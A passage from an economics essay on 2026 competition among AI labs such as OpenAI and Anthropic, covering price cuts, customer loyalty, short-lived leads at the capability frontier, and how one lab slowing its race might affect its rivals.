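| July 30 | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% |
| August 10 | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent |
| Mid-August | Google | Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20% |
| September 22 | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Sol at half the reduced price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
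| September 22 | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra |

Some of these price cuts are larger than they look. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf says this rereading accounts for nearly all of its token costs. OpenAI cut the price of rereading stored text by 60% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a coding agent's bill per token fell by much more than 20%.

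The speed of these changes and the ease of switching both support the view that the labs compete on price. Woolf notes that a programmer can try another company's model by changing a setting. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was reducing both labs' ability to profit from AI.

However, a run of price cuts can't by itself identify the mode, because prices would also fall if both firms' costs fell, with no change in how they compete. In the running example with γ = 0.5, if each firm's cost per unit falls by a dollar, the price falls by 67 cents when they set prices and by 60 cents when they choose quantities.

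Lower costs certainly explain part of the July price cuts. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as passing on efficiency gains. But the gains in OpenAI's developer announcement amount to a saving of about 30%, far less than the 80% cut to Luna's price. Woolf points out that without this cut, Luna would have offered worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to DeepSeek at least as much as to Anthropic.

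### Customers who could switch but often don't

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Many companies host the same open-weight model and compete mainly on price and speed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. Yet in 2025 they consistently accounted for less than 30% of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models.

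That has changed quickly. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a later snapshot of OpenRouter in which open-weight models had 69.1% of the use that could be classified. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so its data probably overstate the shift among businesses in general.

Closed models' prices also used to change much less often. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, these prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Price competition therefore fits 2026 much better than 2025.

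Customers also tend to stick with one model or provider. Among businesses using Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that at least half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their usage. Consumers may be even more loyal. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major provider, according to the investment firm a16z.

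A company can grow rapidly without taking many customers from a rival. In one quarter, Anthropic's share of businesses paying for AI rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, while OpenAI's fell only from 36.8% to 35.2%, according to Ramp's *AI adoption surges past 50%, and it's changing the software market* (2026). When products compete this loosely, a company has less reason to match a rival's price cut.

### What rivals do when a lab cuts its price

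If a concerned lab cuts its price and has enough chips to serve the new customers, its rivals should cut theirs too. With γ = 0.5, a rival with idle chips cuts its price by 25 cents for every dollar the concerned lab cuts. A rival whose capacity limited its sales cuts by 50 cents, because it has already paid for its chips and wants to keep them all in use.

Rivals will respond less to a price cut by a lab with no spare chips, since it can't serve the customers that a lower price attracts. Companies that host open-weight models may not respond to a price cut, because competition has already pushed their prices close to cost. A cheap model for poorer users might therefore draw little response from rivals at the bottom of the market, while a similar cut to the price of a flagship model could start a price war.

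A lab may also keep its price up because it worries about misuse. If labs compete on price, its closed-model rivals should then raise their prices a little, or cut them less than they would have. This effect would be hard to see in 2026 because falling costs were pushing every price down.

### A prize every few months

A new capability still earns a premium, but not for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On November 17, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol, which equalled the original Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index at about 15% of the cost per task. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 matched its flagship Fable 5.1 only three weeks after Fable's launch, at less than half the price per token.

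AI companies' leads over one another have been getting shorter. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. In 2025, the most used model on OpenRouter typically held that position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Whether OpenAI had caught up depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Fable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that they were the top two on another index. Astra came first on a test of work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, thought it was bad at software engineering.

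The eight days between the launches were too short for OpenAI to have built Astra in response. Both companies must have been working towards similar models for months, so the gap doesn't measure how fast one lab can react to the other. We can also infer little from it about the models they haven't released.

The OECD uses "economic frontier" to mean the best AI models available at each price. It finds that a place on this frontier lasts only a few months, and that the number of developers there rose from two to eight in three years. Because the frontier includes cheap models that are far less capable than the top ones, fewer than eight developers may be competing for the lead in capability.

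### Does the winner take most of it?

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. In this working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, each firm invests partly to take a position that another firm would otherwise have had. This benefits the winner but not society, so total investment in the model is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price.

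Quantity competition predicts the opposite. The two strawberry growers supply too little, bringing 800 crates when buyers would take 1,200 for free. Computing capacity should stay scarce if AI companies are mainly competing in quantities, but much of it may eventually sit idle if they are mainly racing for position. The rate limits suggest scarcity for now, but most of the capacity under contract doesn't exist yet.

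Rungcharoenkitkul uses company accounts and disclosed deals to set the size of the effects, but the model assumes that only a few firms will dominate. It shows how wasteful such a race could be, but the 1.5 figure isn't evidence that the winner takes most of the reward. The companies' behaviour might still fit the model even if the assumption is wrong, because their investment depends on what they believe. Fortune (2026) describes the BIS's concern that the big cloud companies are all making the same bet because they expect only a handful of winners.

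Consumer data point the other way. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phone apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. After each of 15 major launches, total daily users rose, by 13.7% on average. ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to 79%, but its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

If a launch really leaves rivals no worse off, it isn't an aggressive move, and rivals have nothing to retreat from. But the market was growing quickly anyway, and ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the other launches. Cohen and colleagues compared the 30 days before each launch with the 30 days after. These windows total 900 days for the 15 launches, almost as long as the whole study, so there were few quiet periods for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some windows overlap and that the study can't establish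 causation.

Phone app use is also a poor measure of the value of leading at the frontier. Over 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, by the study's estimate, and many would barely notice which company had the best model for mathematics. The study is good evidence against a winner-take-all market for everyday assistants, but it doesn't measure what a lab would gain by being first to automate AI research.

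### Could one lead become permanent?

The strongest argument for treating AI as a winner-take-all race is that AI may soon do most AI research. A lab with a slightly better model could then improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs. The OECD lists self-improving AI, user data and the difficulty of switching providers among the things that could entrench a leader.

Faster research doesn't automatically make a lead last longer. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one a month behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 12% more capable. If faster research makes capability double every month, the leader is twice as capable but still only a month ahead.

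To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use that extra capability to hold the follower back. It might outbid the follower for chips, win over the follower's customers, or keep its best model to itself while others work with weaker tools. Long chip leases offer some protection, because a lab that already has a contract is hard to outbid. A follower that copies the leader's published methods may even catch up.

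Nobody has tested this argument. The short leads of the past few years don't refute it, because people still did most of the research then. Even a small chance of a permanent lead could affect how labs behave. Suppose being ahead earns a lab an extra $1 billion a month and a lead usually lasts four months, so winning a round is worth $4 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the next lead will be permanent and worth $500 billion, that chance adds about $50 billion to the expected value of winning. A lab could then be racing mainly for a permanent lead, even if it expects to be overtaken.

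*Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) models the race to artificial general intelligence and finds that an intermediate outcome, or "second prize", and the teams' goals may both be important. A lab that can earn good profits in second place has less to fear from a rival's lead.

### What rivals do when a lab speeds up or holds back

How a firm responds when a rival speeds up its research depends partly on when firms pay for research. The race models describe two ways of paying, and AI labs use both. Labs pay for data centres largely through early commitments, which leads an evenly matched rival to slow down slightly. Once the chips are running, using them for research means turning away customers, and the lab loses that revenue only while the race lasts, which leads a rival to speed up slightly. A concerned lab may therefore slow its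 rivals a little by building new research capacity, but speed them up by moving existing chips into research.

When prizes come every few months, a lab loses less by holding back, because it can skip one round, give up a temporary premium and compete in the next. Its rivals also gain less from its restraint. However, in Gan's model, if three or more labs share a danger and one slows down, the others are more likely to speed up when prizes are small, and more likely to slow down too when there is a chance of a permanent lead.

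Stanford Economic Review (2026) notes that cheap competitors such as DeepSeek could shorten how long a leader earns high profits. That would reduce the reward for innovation, but it could also make firms race harder to avoid dropping out of the leading group. So if one lab slows down, the company just behind it may respond differently from one that is struggling to stay in the race.

### When restraint in the race looks like an attack

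The same chips can train new models or serve customers, so a lab that holds back in the race can expand in the market, and vice versa. Suppose a concerned lab postpones a training run. It still has to pay for its chips, so it uses them to serve more customers.

If the lab had been using half of its chips for research, moving a tenth of all its chips to serving customers would increase what it can sell by a fifth. In the running example with γ = 0.5, its output rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Its rival cuts output from 0.40 to 0.38, and the rival's profit falls by about 10%. The rival has more time to catch up in the race but less money for research, and its managers may feel under attack.

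The opposite happens when a lab moves chips into research. It has less to sell, so its rivals can charge more and earn more, even as they fall behind in capability.

This also makes the news harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22, ten days after Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development. The headline of Nolan's article was a question about what had happened to the slowdown, but according to the article, neither launch was a major step up in capability. Two labs could slow their race for the frontier while competing harder for customers, at least until one of them spent the extra revenue on a bigger training run.
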